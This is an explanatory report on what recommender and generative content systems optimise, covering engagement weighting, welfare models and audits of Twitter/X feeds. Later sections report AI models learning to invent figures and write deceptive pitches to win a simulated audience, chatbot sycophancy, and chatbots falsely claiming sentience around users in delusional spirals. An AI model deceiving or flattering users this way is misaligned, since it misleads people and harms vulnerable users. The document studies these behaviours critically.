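# What AI content systems could optimise instead of engagement, and how well they can be steered

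## What is a content system told to maximise?

A content system is software that selects, ranks or generates the posts, videos, adverts or replies that a person sees online. The most familiar kind is the recommender, which picks existing items from a catalogue and orders them for each user. Recommenders fill the main feeds of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube, LinkedIn and X, along with many smaller parts of those apps. On Instagram, according to Meta's *Journey to 1000 models* (2025), they also determine which comments appear in the feed, which notifications are treated as important and whom a user might want to tag. Chatbots and other generative models are also content systems, but they create new content.

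Developers train or tune each of these systems to increase some quantity, called its objective or target. On most large feeds that quantity is mainly predicted engagement, an estimate of how likely a user is to click, like, reply to, share or keep watching an item. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) lists Facebook, LinkedIn, Instagram, Twitter and Reddit among the platforms that switched to it from chronological order or some other method. Much of the reason is commercial. A platform funded by advertising earns more when people spend more time on it, and their activity also supplies data for targeting adverts (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, *Better Feeds*, 2025).

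### From catalogue to screen

X publishes the code for its For You feed and updated it in May 2026, so it is easy to trace how the feed handles a request. When a user opens the feed, the software loads that person's recent engagement history and the list of accounts they follow. It then gathers candidate posts from a store of recent posts by followed accounts and from a search across posts by everyone else. Engineers call this stage retrieval. Platforms need it because examining the whole catalogue closely for every request would take too much computation.

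The search uses two neural networks, together called a two-tower model. One network turns the user's history into a list of numbers, and the other produces one for each post. Training brings a user's list close to the lists of posts that the user engaged with. Meta's *Scaling Instagram Explore recommendations system* (2023) explains that the method is fast because the software can compute the lists for posts in advance, so a request needs only one new calculation for the user and a search for the nearest posts. The results are rough because neither network can use information about the user and the post together, which is usually the most informative kind.

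Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts by authors the user has blocked. To rank the rest, a larger model uses the user's history to estimate the probability of fifteen different actions for each post, from liking and replying to blocking the author and reporting the post. A formula combines the fifteen probabilities into one score. The software then lowers the scores of posts by authors who appear repeatedly, sorts the posts and keeps the top ones. It runs a final check for spam and violent material and mixes in adverts before showing the feed.

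Meta's *Instagram Explore AI system* (updated June 2026) describes how items are chosen for Explore, the page where Instagram users discover new photos and videos. Retrieval fetches up to 1,500 items, a light model keeps 100 of them, and a heavier model puts those in their final order. According to Meta's 2023 account, engineers trained the light model to predict which items the heavier one would rank at the top, so the heavier model's target also influences which items reach it. Neither model can score an item that retrieval hasn't fetched. In *CTRL-Rec*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025) raise this as an objection to systems that only reorder a finished list, since reordering can't supply what a user asked for if the pool holds little of it.

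### The score

Carroll and colleagues write the standard score as a weighted sum:

score(u, i) = Σₖ wₖ fₖ(u, i)

Here u is the user and i is the item. Each fₖ is one signal about the pair, typically the predicted probability of one action, and wₖ is the weight on that signal. Signals can also be predicted amounts. *Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023) reproduces a leaked TikTok formula that includes expected playing time next to the probabilities of a like, a comment and a play. Some signals depend only on the item, such as the likelihood that it breaks the platform's rules. Weights can be negative. X puts negative weights on predicted blocks, mutes and reports, which push a post down. Signals also don't all have to measure engagement. Facebook's feed draws on over 100 prediction models, and Meta describes one that estimates whether a user would call a post "worth your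 time" in a survey.

A small invented example shows how much depends on the weights. Suppose a platform must choose which of two videos to put first. For video A, the models predict a 0.10 chance of a like, a 0.60 chance that the user watches to the end and a 0.30 chance that the user would tell a survey the video was worth their time. For video B the figures are 0.06, 0.40 and 0.80. The platform gives a like a weight of 5, a finished view a weight of 2 and the survey answer no weight at all. Then

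A = 5 × 0.10 + 2 × 0.60 = 1.7
B = 5 × 0.06 + 2 × 0.40 = 1.1

and A goes first. Now let the survey answer have weight w. A scores 1.7 + 0.3w and B scores 1.1 + 0.8w, so B overtakes A once 0.5w exceeds 0.6, that is, once w exceeds 1.2.

| Survey weight | Score of A | Score of B | Shown first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.70 | 1.10 | A |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.90 | A |
| 1.2 | 2.06 | 2.06 | tie |
| 2 | 2.30 | 2.70 | B |

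The predictions are the same in every row. Only the relative size of the weights matters, so doubling all three would not change the order. The survey weight needed to put video B first depends heavily on how good the predictions are. If the survey model had predicted 0.50 for B instead of 0.80, B's lead on that signal would shrink from 0.5 to 0.2, and the survey weight would have to be above 3.

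Real formulas are more complicated. Instagram's main feed multiplies some groups of terms together. Some platforms write rules for how much each kind of past behaviour is worth, then train a network to produce the score directly. In both cases, someone still has to decide how much a like counts relative to a finished view.

### How platforms choose the weights

Milli and colleagues reported in 2023 that employees typically set the weights by hand, guided by A/B tests, user surveys and their own judgement. In an A/B test, the platform randomly assigns some users to a version of the feed with changed weights, leaves the others on the existing version, and compares the two groups after a week or two. Because the assignment is random, any difference beyond the usual noise comes from the change.

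Much of this work is now semi-automated. In Bayesian optimisation, engineers specify which weights may vary, which metric they want to raise and how far they will let other metrics fall. A statistical procedure then picks which settings to try next based on earlier results. Meta wrote in 2023 that the process could take more than a month. By October 2026, Instagram was tuning its main feed's weights this way against a few headline metrics (Chen, Wang and colleagues, *Baseline and Incremental*, 2026). In *AgenticRecTune* (2026), AI agents propose the settings, and the platform tests them on randomly divided traffic.

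Chen and colleagues also show what such tests can detect. They tested six terms in the Instagram formula over the same seven days, each in its own experiment with four groups of users that each made up 3% of traffic. One term rewards posts that a viewer is likely to share outside the app. The group with the full term made about 59% more of those shares than the group without it, but its number of sessions (visits to the app) was only 0.088% higher. A weight can evidently have a large effect on the behaviour it targets and very little on the outcome the company cares about. Chance differences can also be mistaken for effects this small. The six experiments produced 270 comparisons, of which about fourteen would have looked significant by chance, so the team judged each term only on the metrics it would have needed to change to justify its launch. Gains also do not necessarily last. One term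 was launched because it raised sessions by 0.066%, but eight weeks later, after engineers had retuned the formula around it, the team could no longer detect that gain.

An A/B test needs a metric, and that metric is itself an objective. The common statement that platforms "maximise engagement" is therefore ambiguous. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels at which it could be true. A company has overall goals, such as revenue or daily users. Teams have goals that they measure over six to twelve months, against a group of users who received none of the new features. Individual launches have to pass tests of a week or two. The lowest level is the formula, which weights predicted clicks and likes. Engineers choose those weights to raise the metrics at the higher levels, so a formula with many different signals can still serve a narrow purpose if every launch has to increase time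 spent.

LinkedIn's feed formula closely matches the main metrics it uses to judge a new model. The formula rewards long looks at a post and "contributions" (likes, comments and shares), while the metrics are time spent and the volume of likes, comments and reshares. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that a new ranking model raised time spent by 2.10% and the volume of likes, comments and reshares by 3.52%. Instagram allows some exceptions. Chen and colleagues describe one term that engineers launched because it raised a measure of interest in posts from accounts the viewer does not follow, although it reduced time spent in the feed by 0.118%.

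Platforms often say they care most about the long run, but they cannot easily tune their systems for it. Cunningham and colleagues found no agreed method for estimating which weights would keep the most users coming back. Testing this would take many large, long experiments, and records of ordinary use are misleading because heavy users differ from light ones in ways the platform does not observe.

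### Systems that generate

A chatbot or video generator produces new content instead of ranking items from a catalogue. Its developers collect feedback on its outputs, such as ratings, thumbs-up clicks or choices between two answers, and often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict that feedback. They then adjust the generating model to make outputs with high predicted scores more likely. The feedback sets the target, as the weighted sum does in a feed. Chen and colleagues note that a new term in Instagram's formula takes hours to ship and is as quick to undo. In a generating model, training spreads the target's effect across the whole network, so no single number corresponds to it. Generative recommenders, which produce the codes of catalogue items one token at a time, fall between feeds and systems that generate new content.

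### Proxies and preferences

Every signal in the formula is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for one that is hard to measure. Likes, for example, stand in for whether a video was worth watching, which a platform cannot observe directly. A measure becomes less accurate when it is used as a target, a problem known as Goodhart's law after the economist Charles Goodhart.

Milli and colleagues model the prediction for each behaviour as the sum of four parts: the item's true value to the user, a bias that makes people do this particular thing regardless of value, random error, and the effort a producer puts into provoking the behaviour. A ranker that picks the items with the highest totals will pick some for their value and others because of bias, error or producer effort. If producers make no such effort, the best weight for the user is proportional to how closely a behaviour tracks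 value, divided by the variance of its prediction. A behaviour that tracks value twice as closely as another but has four times the variance should get half the weight. The most meaningful signal therefore doesn't always get the largest weight, which is a problem for surveys because few people answer them.

When producers in the model respond to the weights, two rivals make equal efforts, the efforts cancel out in the ranking, and the user is no worse off. This result assumes that an item's true value stays fixed while its maker chases clicks. Facebook's experience suggests otherwise, because what people posted changed along with the ranking. When the company introduced emoji reactions, it gave each of them five times the weight of an ordinary like, and internal evidence later linked the heavy weight on the angry reaction to more misinformation, toxicity and low-quality content. Leaked documents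 also recorded complaints from European political parties that a change to the algorithm had pushed them towards negative messages and more extreme positions.

Even a sincere like is hard to interpret. On Instagram, Chen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.69 between a viewer's predicted chance of liking a post and that viewer's past rate of liking. Much of the prediction therefore reflects the viewer's habits rather than the post.

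Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which are inferred from behaviour such as clicks and watch time, from stated preferences, which people report in survey answers or written requests. The two can conflict. Moehring and colleagues repeat the analogy of a party guest who empties a bowl of crisps, which the host takes as a reason to refill it, though the guest had meant to eat better. Stated preferences can also mislead, and they depend heavily on the survey question. In the example of the two videos, raising the survey weight past 1.2 means trusting what users would say over what they would do.

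Choosing a target and getting a system to follow it are separate problems. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Ranking Utility Tuning in the Ad Recommender System* (2025) describes how Pinterest engineers used reinforcement learning, which learns by trial and error against a reward, to set the weights for ranking adverts. In one variant, the reward concentrated on revenue, and revenue rose, generally at the expense of engagement. The system followed its reward, so any objection to that result is an objection to the target. In *Weight Coding* (2026), AI agents edited the internal parameters of a two-tower retrieval model to find more items of every engagement type, including saves. In live tests on groups of about 10 million users, every edited model increased closeups (views of a single item in detail), because the training data favoured them, but saves sometimes fell. To increase saves, the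 researchers ran new searches with saves as the explicit target and penalties for losing clicks.

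## When does maximising engagement give users what they do not want?

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows that a platform whose only goal is to make its users happy, but which can see only what they do, can still make them worse off by raising engagement. The example of the party guest with the bowl of crisps comes from this paper.

### Impulse and considered judgement

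The model splits each user into two decision-makers. An impulsive one, "system 1", reacts to whatever is on the screen. A considered one, "system 2", thinks ahead, and the authors treat its preferences as what the user really wants. Four quantities describe a visit:

- v is the average value of an item to system 2 while it is still interested.
- W is what the user could have gained by spending the same time elsewhere.
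- q, the "span", is the probability after each item that system 2 still wants more. On average it wants 1/(1 − q) items.
- p, the "moreishness", is the probability that an item triggers system 1, in which case the user moves on to the next item without considering whether to leave.

While system 2 is interested, each item brings a net gain of v − W. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it, but the user can leave only when an item fails to trigger system 1. That takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one costs W. So

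expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

System 2 also decides whether to open the app at all, and stays away if it expects negative welfare. Take W = 1, v = 2 and q = 0.8, and let only the moreishness change:

| Moreishness p | Items viewed per visit | Welfare per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.83 (five sixths) | 10 | 0 |
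| 0.9 | 0 (user stays away) | 0 |

A platform that moved down this table would see session length rise steadily until the user abruptly quit. When only moreishness varies, the level that maximises engagement always leaves the user with zero welfare.

If p stays at zero and the span rises to 0.875, the user again views 8 items, but welfare is 8 instead of 2. Session length is the same in both cases, so the platform cannot tell from it which change it has made.

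Engagement and welfare can also diverge without impulse. With p = 0, v = 1.4 and q = 0.9, the user views 10 items and gets welfare of 4, which is less than the 5 in the first row of the table. An example is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in their model, whenever the most engaging content differs from the best content, it is either more moreish, or longer in span and lower in value.

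Moreishness is also not always bad, since people are often glad to have seen content that grips them. If value rises with moreishness, for example as v = 2 + 0.8p, welfare climbs from 5 to 6 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls. Up to that point, a platform that raises moreishness to increase engagement does what its users would want.

### Users who settle for less

People with no inner conflict can lose out too. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models a platform that shows two items at each visit, from which the user picks the better one or neither. Popular items are worth about the same to everyone. Niche items are worth −1 to most people and (1 − f)/f to a small fraction f, so their average value across all users is zero. If one user in a hundred is a fan, for example, a niche item is worth 99 to that person.

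Engagement here means that a user picks an item. With popular items worth 1 on average, a user who sees two of them picks one about 84% of the time. Swapping one for a niche item cuts that to about 76% for everyone who isn't a fan. A fan would pick something almost every time, but that adds at most 16 percentage points, and only for one user in a hundred. A delighted fan's click counts the same as a click from someone mildly interested. A patient platform might accept a short-term loss of engagement to find fans of niche items if there were enough of them. But Besbes and colleagues prove that, however patient the platform is, it maximises engagement by never showing a niche item if fans are rare enough.

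The alternative policy starts by showing one item of each kind, then goes back to popular items for users who pass over the niche one. It doesn't measure how much users enjoy the items. For a platform that cares only about the current visit, this policy reduces engagement by 10.6% and raises users' average benefit by 29.3%. If the platform counts each visit as worth 99% of the one before, the policy reduces engagement by 0.12% and raises average benefit by 53.4%, because the exploration ends early and users who like niche items keep benefiting.

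Those gains apply to a limiting case in which fans become vanishingly rare and the value to each fan grows to match, so the whole improvement goes to very few people. In simulations with other distributions of taste, and with a platform that was not told what users valued, the conflict between engagement and benefit again appeared when few users liked niche items.

*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), which draws on experimental evidence from Netflix, models viewers in a way that leads to the opposite result. In its model, moving people from a popular default to the title that suits them best raises engagement. The gain comes from viewers who would watch nothing if offered the popular title but are just interested enough to watch the better match. Whether maximising engagement neglects minority tastes therefore depends on what under-served viewers do. If they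 stop watching, the platform sees engagement fall and has a reason to improve their recommendations, but if they settle for something popular, its figures still look fine.

### What creators make

Both of those models take the catalogue as given. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, let creators respond to the ranking. Each creator chooses how much effort to put into quality and how much to put into tricks, such as sensational wording or a misleading thumbnail. In their main example,

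engagement score = quality + tricks

user's benefit = quality − tricks/t + a

creator's cost = quality + g × tricks

Here t is the user's tolerance for tricks, a is the benefit of a post made with no effort, and g, which is below 1, makes tricks take less effort than quality. The user is willing to consume only items with a benefit of at least zero, and the platform shows the highest-scoring of these. A creator earns 1 if their item is shown.

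Suppose t = 1, a = 1 and g = 0.1, and two creators each have a budget of 0.65. One spends it all on quality, for a score of 0.65 and a user benefit of 1.65. The other produces 0.5 of quality and 1.5 of tricks, for a score of 2 and a user benefit of zero. The platform shows the second post because it scores higher, and the user is no better off than if they had stayed away.

The second creator still needs some quality, because a post with that many tricks and no quality would drive the user away. In equilibrium (where no creator can gain by changing strategy alone), the posts with the most tricks therefore tend to have the most quality, and even good articles carry clickbait headlines. Immorlica and colleagues looked for this pattern in survey data on tweets and found that tweets that seemed angrier tended to have more likes. The correlation was 0.13 in Twitter's algorithmic feed and 0.09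 in the chronological one. Both correlations are weak, and the test uses likes to measure quality, even though a tweet may get likes because it is angry.

In the model, if all users are equally tolerant and effortless posts have some value, ranking by engagement leaves people worse off than picking posts at random. Random picks give creators no reason to try, so users get effortless posts worth a. Under engagement ranking, creators compete in ways that push the user's benefit towards zero. Such competition did users no harm in the earlier model by Milli, Pierson and Garg because an item's value stayed fixed, whereas in this model creators' tricks reduce that value.

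When users differ in tolerance, ranking by engagement can be better or worse for them than random picks. It can even produce less engagement than ranking by quality would, because each creator aims at one type of user, has a smaller audience to win, and invests less. A platform would struggle to act on this, since it cannot observe quality directly.

One of the paper's results is relevant to X's decision to publish its ranking code. When users are equally tolerant of tricks, the average quality of what they consume falls as tricks take more effort, because creators keep competing through tricks and have less effort left for quality. Keeping the ranking formula secret makes tricks take more effort, since creators have to work out what it rewards. The paper therefore suggests that publishing the formula could raise quality. But higher quality would not necessarily make users better off. In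 the model, when tricks take no effort, creators add enough of them to cancel the whole benefit to users.

### Why engagement is often a reasonable target

Platforms have good practical reasons to rely on engagement. Almost every item shown produces behaviour that they can record within seconds and at no extra cost, whereas surveys yield orders of magnitude less data. As Kleinberg and colleagues point out, an altruistic outsider who built a browser add-on to rerank the feed would face the same shortage of survey data and also end up sorting by engagement.

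Engagement also tracks value when no content is very moreish and all of it is of roughly equal value. Maximising session length then gives users nearly the best result available. The paper compares such content to salad, which a host can safely keep refilling. In the running example, if p never exceeds 0.05 and v stays within 0.05 of 2, the paper's bound puts the user's loss at no more than about 0.6, out of a welfare of roughly 5.

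*Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) cites a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues, which found that personalised rankings gave consumers substantial but uneven gains over a list of bestsellers. A bestseller list is easy to beat, so the result supports learning individual tastes more than it supports optimising any particular target.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that a platform use its scarce survey answers to find out which situation it is in, by checking whether people rate long sessions higher or lower than short ones. In their model, ratings eventually fall as sessions get longer if moreishness exceeds span, and eventually rise if span exceeds moreishness. The platform could then keep using engagement for the kinds of content where it works.

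### What Twitter's ranking selected

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compares what Twitter's algorithm chose with what users said they wanted. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 people in the United States who used Twitter at least a few times a week. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets, shown in random order. The researchers had registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance.

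The table gives the difference between the algorithmic and chronological tweets in standard deviations, a unit based on how much each answer varied across the chronological tweets. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

| Outcome | Algorithmic minus chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of the tweet | +0.24 |
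| Hostility to the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Reader's view of political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader wants tweets like this | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, political tweets only | −0.18 |

The last two rows matter most for whether users got what they wanted. Overall, people slightly preferred the algorithm's choices to the chronological ones, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological ones. Twitter's internal experiments had already found that the algorithmic feed made people spend more time on the site, so the feed that increased use was not the one whose political tweets people said they preferred.

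Maximising engagement may give users what they do not want partly because people often interact with things they object to. *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026) finds that X's algorithm amplifies posts that conflict with many users' values, particularly Democrats'. The researchers suggest that Democrats reply to such posts to argue, and that the algorithm learns from the replies and shows them more, but they have not yet tested this explanation with an experiment.

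Milli and colleagues also built each person a third feed from the ten tweets, out of the twenty or so collected, that the person most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's feed, but hostility fell almost entirely because attacks on the reader's own side disappeared. The share of tweets attacking the other side stayed about the same. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets greatly reduced this problem. However, the pool was small, and half of it had been chosen for engagement. A platform choosing from its whole catalogue might find civil posts from the other side that people would welcome.

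Since each person rated both sets of tweets, differences between people cannot explain the results. The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and rating twenty tweets in a row is unlike scrolling. The audit also compares only selections from what people had already posted, so it does not measure whether the algorithm changes what people write or whom they follow.

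### Turning X's algorithm on and off

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) examined whom people follow. In the summer of 2023, they paid active X users in the United States to use a randomly assigned feed, either algorithmic or chronological, for about seven weeks. The final sample was 4,965 people. About three quarters had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand, so the researchers could separately measure the effects of turning the algorithm on and turning it off.

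Turning on X's algorithmic feed raised engagement. Among people who started on the chronological feed, 82% of those moved to the algorithmic one reported using X no less than before, against 77% of those who stayed. The opinions of those who were moved also shifted in a conservative direction, by 0.12 standard deviations across all the questions on policy and current events. They gave more priority to issues such as immigration and crime, were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and took a less favourable view of Ukraine's president. Republicans and independents seem to have accounted for the shift, although the sample was too small to be sure.

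Turning the algorithm off had no comparable effect, which the researchers attribute to the accounts people follow. The algorithmic feed contained more posts by political activists and far fewer by news organisations (11% of posts, against 27% in the chronological feed). People who were new to it began following conservative activists, and they kept following those accounts after turning the algorithm off. Their chronological feeds therefore contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. People who had actively chosen the chronological feed may also differ from the rest in ways the survey did not capture.

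The experiment found no significant change, in either direction, in party loyalty, affective polarisation (how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other) or wellbeing. Because it compared X's whole algorithm with no algorithm, it also can't show whether optimising for engagement caused the changes it did find. Gauthier and colleagues note that the effects may depend on the preferences of the platform's owner. A conservative tilt could come from an engagement formula, if conservative posts drew more replies, or from a deliberate choice.

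### Which harms have experiments shown?

The evidence is strongest for immediate effects. Twitter's ranking selected angrier and more hostile posts than a chronological feed, and readers reported feeling worse about their political opponents after reading them. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) adds experimental evidence on one mechanism. On an artificial platform, people with more extreme views interacted more, so a ranking that combined personalisation with rewards for engagement moved the posts they liked up the list. More moderate people then saw those posts and also interacted with them. Participants may behave differently on a real site. An earlier paper, *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, linked posts about political opponents to higher engagement on Facebook and Twitter in the years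 before the 2020 US election, but it describes its results as correlational.

There is weaker evidence that maximising engagement causes lasting polarisation. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, review experiments run with Meta in which chronological feeds, fewer reshares and less content from like-minded sources all left political attitudes unchanged. Experiments that rerank posts specifically to reduce hostility have had small effects, which are discussed under social goals.

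Claims that maximising engagement harms mental health and erodes trust rest mostly on inference. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that both harms follow from training systems on fast, emotional reactions. On this account, when teenagers linger over images of idealised bodies out of envy, the system shows them more, and they feel worse. The steps are plausible, and studies find that heavier users of digital platforms tend to have poorer mental health. But the paper does not test the argument, and Lerman acknowledges that researchers still dispute whether social media causes the harm.

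The effect on creators is especially hard to test. An experiment that moves a few thousand people to a different feed leaves everyone else's feed unchanged, so creators have no reason to change what they make. Participants on a chronological feed still see posts written to do well in an engagement ranking. If the main damage is to what people post, as the clickbait model implies, these experiments will understate it. To measure it, researchers would have to change the ranking for a whole community, including its creators, and wait for the creators to adapt.

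## What changes when the system creates the content as well as choosing it?

A recommender can only choose from content that already exists. If one news post in fifty exaggerates, it can move those posts to the top, but it cannot write more of them. It affects what people make only indirectly, when creators notice which posts do well and change what they produce. A generative model can produce any text or video within its abilities, and training on people's reactions makes it more likely to produce whatever people favoured. It can therefore learn the tricks that human creators use in the clickbait model, without waiting for a writer to discover that a sensational detail gets a better reaction.

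The same freedom can help users, because a generator can write an explanation that nobody has posted. The benefit depends largely on whether the reactions used in training reflect how good the content is or only how appealing it looks.

### Competing for a simulated audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing. El and Zou instructed the models to stay faithful to the source and, in the social media task, also to aim for the most likes.

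The audience was a language model too. GPT-4o-mini played 20 characters, some from films, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each character read two messages based on the same source, wrote some thoughts about them, and chose which product to buy, which candidate to support or which post to like.

El and Zou compared two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, the model writes two messages, the audience votes, and the researchers discard the loser. They then train the model to make the winning message, along with the reasoning the model wrote before it, more likely:

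loss = −log P(winner | source)

The other method, text feedback, also trains the model to predict what each of the 20 characters wrote about the two messages:

loss = −log P(winner | source) − Σᵢ log P(thoughtsᵢ | source, both messages)

A vote shows only which pitch won, while the comments can show which part of it appealed.

Some invented numbers illustrate how voting can change what a model writes. Suppose that a model embellishes a share p of its drafts, and that an embellished draft beats a plain one 60% of the time. The share of embellished drafts among the winners is then

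p² + 2p(1 − p) × 0.6

If 10% of posts are embellished, 11.8% of the winners are. El and Zou ran one round, but if the model learned to match the winners' share exactly and the process repeated, embellishment would reach 22% after five rounds and 43% after ten. A recommender whose users had the same taste would show more embellished posts, but these would still make up 10% of the catalogue until creators responded.

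### How large were the harms?

El and Zou measured success by having the characters choose between messages from a trained model and from its untrained version. If both messages were equally appealing, each would win 50% of the time. The reported gains are percentage points above that, so a "6.3% increase in sales" means the trained model's pitch won 56.3% of the time.

To measure harm, the researchers had GPT-4o answer a yes-or-no question about each message. For sales, the question was whether the pitch involved unfair or deceptive practices. For disinformation, it was whether the message introduced numbers that were not in the source, so a false statement without a number would pass. Other questions covered populist phrases, such as "take back", and encouragement of dangerous or illegal acts. The researchers checked 20 answers to each question by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 18 of them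 for every question except the one about dangerous acts, where GPT-4o missed four harmful posts.

The abstract that El and Zou presented at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, pairs each gain with a harm:

- Sales rose 6.3%, with 14.0% more deceptive marketing.
- Vote share rose 4.9%, with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric.
- Engagement rose 7.5%, with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour.

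The social media figures all come from one trained model, but the sales figures come from two versions of Llama, and the election figures combine Llama's gain with Qwen's harms. The table pairs each win rate with the harm from the same model.

| Task, model and method | Win rate | Type of harm | Before training | After training | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | Deceptive pitch | 2.28% | 2.41% | +5.7% |
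| Sales, Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | Deceptive pitch | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14.0% |
| Elections, Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 52.4% | Invented number | 5.70% | 6.97% | +22.3% |
| Elections, Llama, text feedback | 54.9% | Invented number | 5.08% | 6.41% | +26.2% |
| Social media, Qwen, text feedback | 57.5% | Invented number | 1.66% | 4.79% | +188.6% |
| Social media, Llama, text feedback | 52.4% | Invented number | 7.78% | 5.53% | −28.9% |

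The headline figures for harm are relative changes from low starting rates, while the figures for success are in percentage points. Comparing "7.5%" with "188.6%" therefore makes the harm look far larger than the gain. Qwen's win rate rose by 7.5 percentage points, and its rate of posts with invented numbers rose by 3.1 points, or about 31 more posts per thousand. The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing amounts to about three more deceptive pitches per thousand.

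Llama's increase of three pitches in a thousand may be noise. GPT-4o checked each set of pitches three times. In two checks it flagged 2.54% of Llama's pitches both before and after training, so the whole increase came from the other check. Qwen's increase in invented numbers is much less likely to be noise. The three checks gave rates of 1.56% to 1.76% before training and 4.69% to 4.89% after. Some of the invented numbers were close to the reported ones. In one post about a bombing, the trained model gave 80 deaths where the article reported at least 78.

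Harm rose in 18 of the 20 combinations of model, training method and question. It is less clear that the harm helped the models win. Qwen's rate of deceptive sales pitches rose from 0.91% to 1.43% under rejection fine-tuning, but its pitches won only 50.1% of their contests. Llama's posts won more likes after training and contained fewer invented numbers. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Average gains were mostly larger with this audience, but harm rose in only 13 of the 20 combinations. Since the researchers compared the trained models only with the untrained ones and with each other, some of the harm may come from fine-tuning itself rather than from what the audience rewarded.

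The simulated audience is another limitation. Its members saw two posts in a feed, with no article to check them against, and El and Zou note that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabrications. They cite evidence that GPT-4's predictions of survey experiment results had a correlation of 0.85 with the actual results across 70 experiments, but also warnings that simulated people misrepresent real ones. Even a simulated audience that is accurate on average may differ from real people in ways that a model trained to please it can learn to exploit. Training on real reactions avoids that problem, and developers have already used real clicks to train models that write advertising text, as the next section describes.

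In the experiment, Qwen invented more numbers as it learned to win likes, even though it was instructed to stay faithful to the source. A provider can also refuse to do the training. When El and Zou tried to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, OpenAI rejected the election task but accepted the other two.

### Chatbots and approval

Chatbot developers commonly train on raters' approval of single answers, which is a different target from time spent. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this training works when people can judge success immediately, as with a summary or a piece of code. It works less well for advice about relationships or hard decisions, because the answer people want to hear may not be the one that helps them. Commercial pressures, such as retention goals and charging by use, also give developers a reason to keep the conversation going.

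Anderson and colleagues expect the failure to be sycophancy, by which they mean agreement or endorsement that the facts don't justify. A chatbot can comfort someone who is upset without endorsing that person's account of a quarrel, but a rater who prefers the warmer answer may reward both the comfort and the endorsement. They cite Cheng and colleagues' finding that sycophantic models made people more dependent on the models and less inclined to act for others' benefit.

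In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a leading ChatGPT model, after users reported that it validated them too much. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's review acknowledged that the company had not treated the problem as a safety concern serious enough to block the launch. Anderson and colleagues take the withdrawal as a sign that flattery is not a rare accident when developers optimise for short-term approval. The withdrawal alone doesn't show which training signal made the model so agreeable, but it does show that approval of single answers can differ from approval of the assistant as a whole. People may pick the more flattering of two answers and still object to an assistant that flatters them constantly. Users have also complained when ChatGPT became colder.

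### Affection and long conversations

If a chatbot is trained to hold people's attention, it might learn to express affection. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on what happens around such messages. It uses 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had suffered psychological harm from using chatbots, according to the users or their families. A language model labelled the messages using 28 categories, such as whether a user expressed a delusional belief or a chatbot claimed to be sentient. On a sample of 560 messages, its labels agreed moderately well with the researchers' own, about as well as the researchers agreed with each other.

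More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and 21.2% misrepresented the chatbot as sentient. Messages that expressed romantic interest or friendship tended to appear close to claims of sentience and to be followed by substantially longer conversations.

This correlation could arise in several ways. A declaration of love may keep someone talking. But a person already absorbed in a conversation is more likely both to exchange such declarations and to stay, and Moore and colleagues say that the messages could promote heavy use or result from it. Or the person might stay because of the claims of sentience that appear nearby. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to randomly vary how a chatbot responds to affection and compare how long people stay.

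Every participant had reported harm, and the researchers left out logs with no evidence of delusions, so the percentages describe severe cases and don't measure how common they are. Chat logs also don't reveal what a model's developers trained it to do, so they can't show that a reward for engagement produced the affection.

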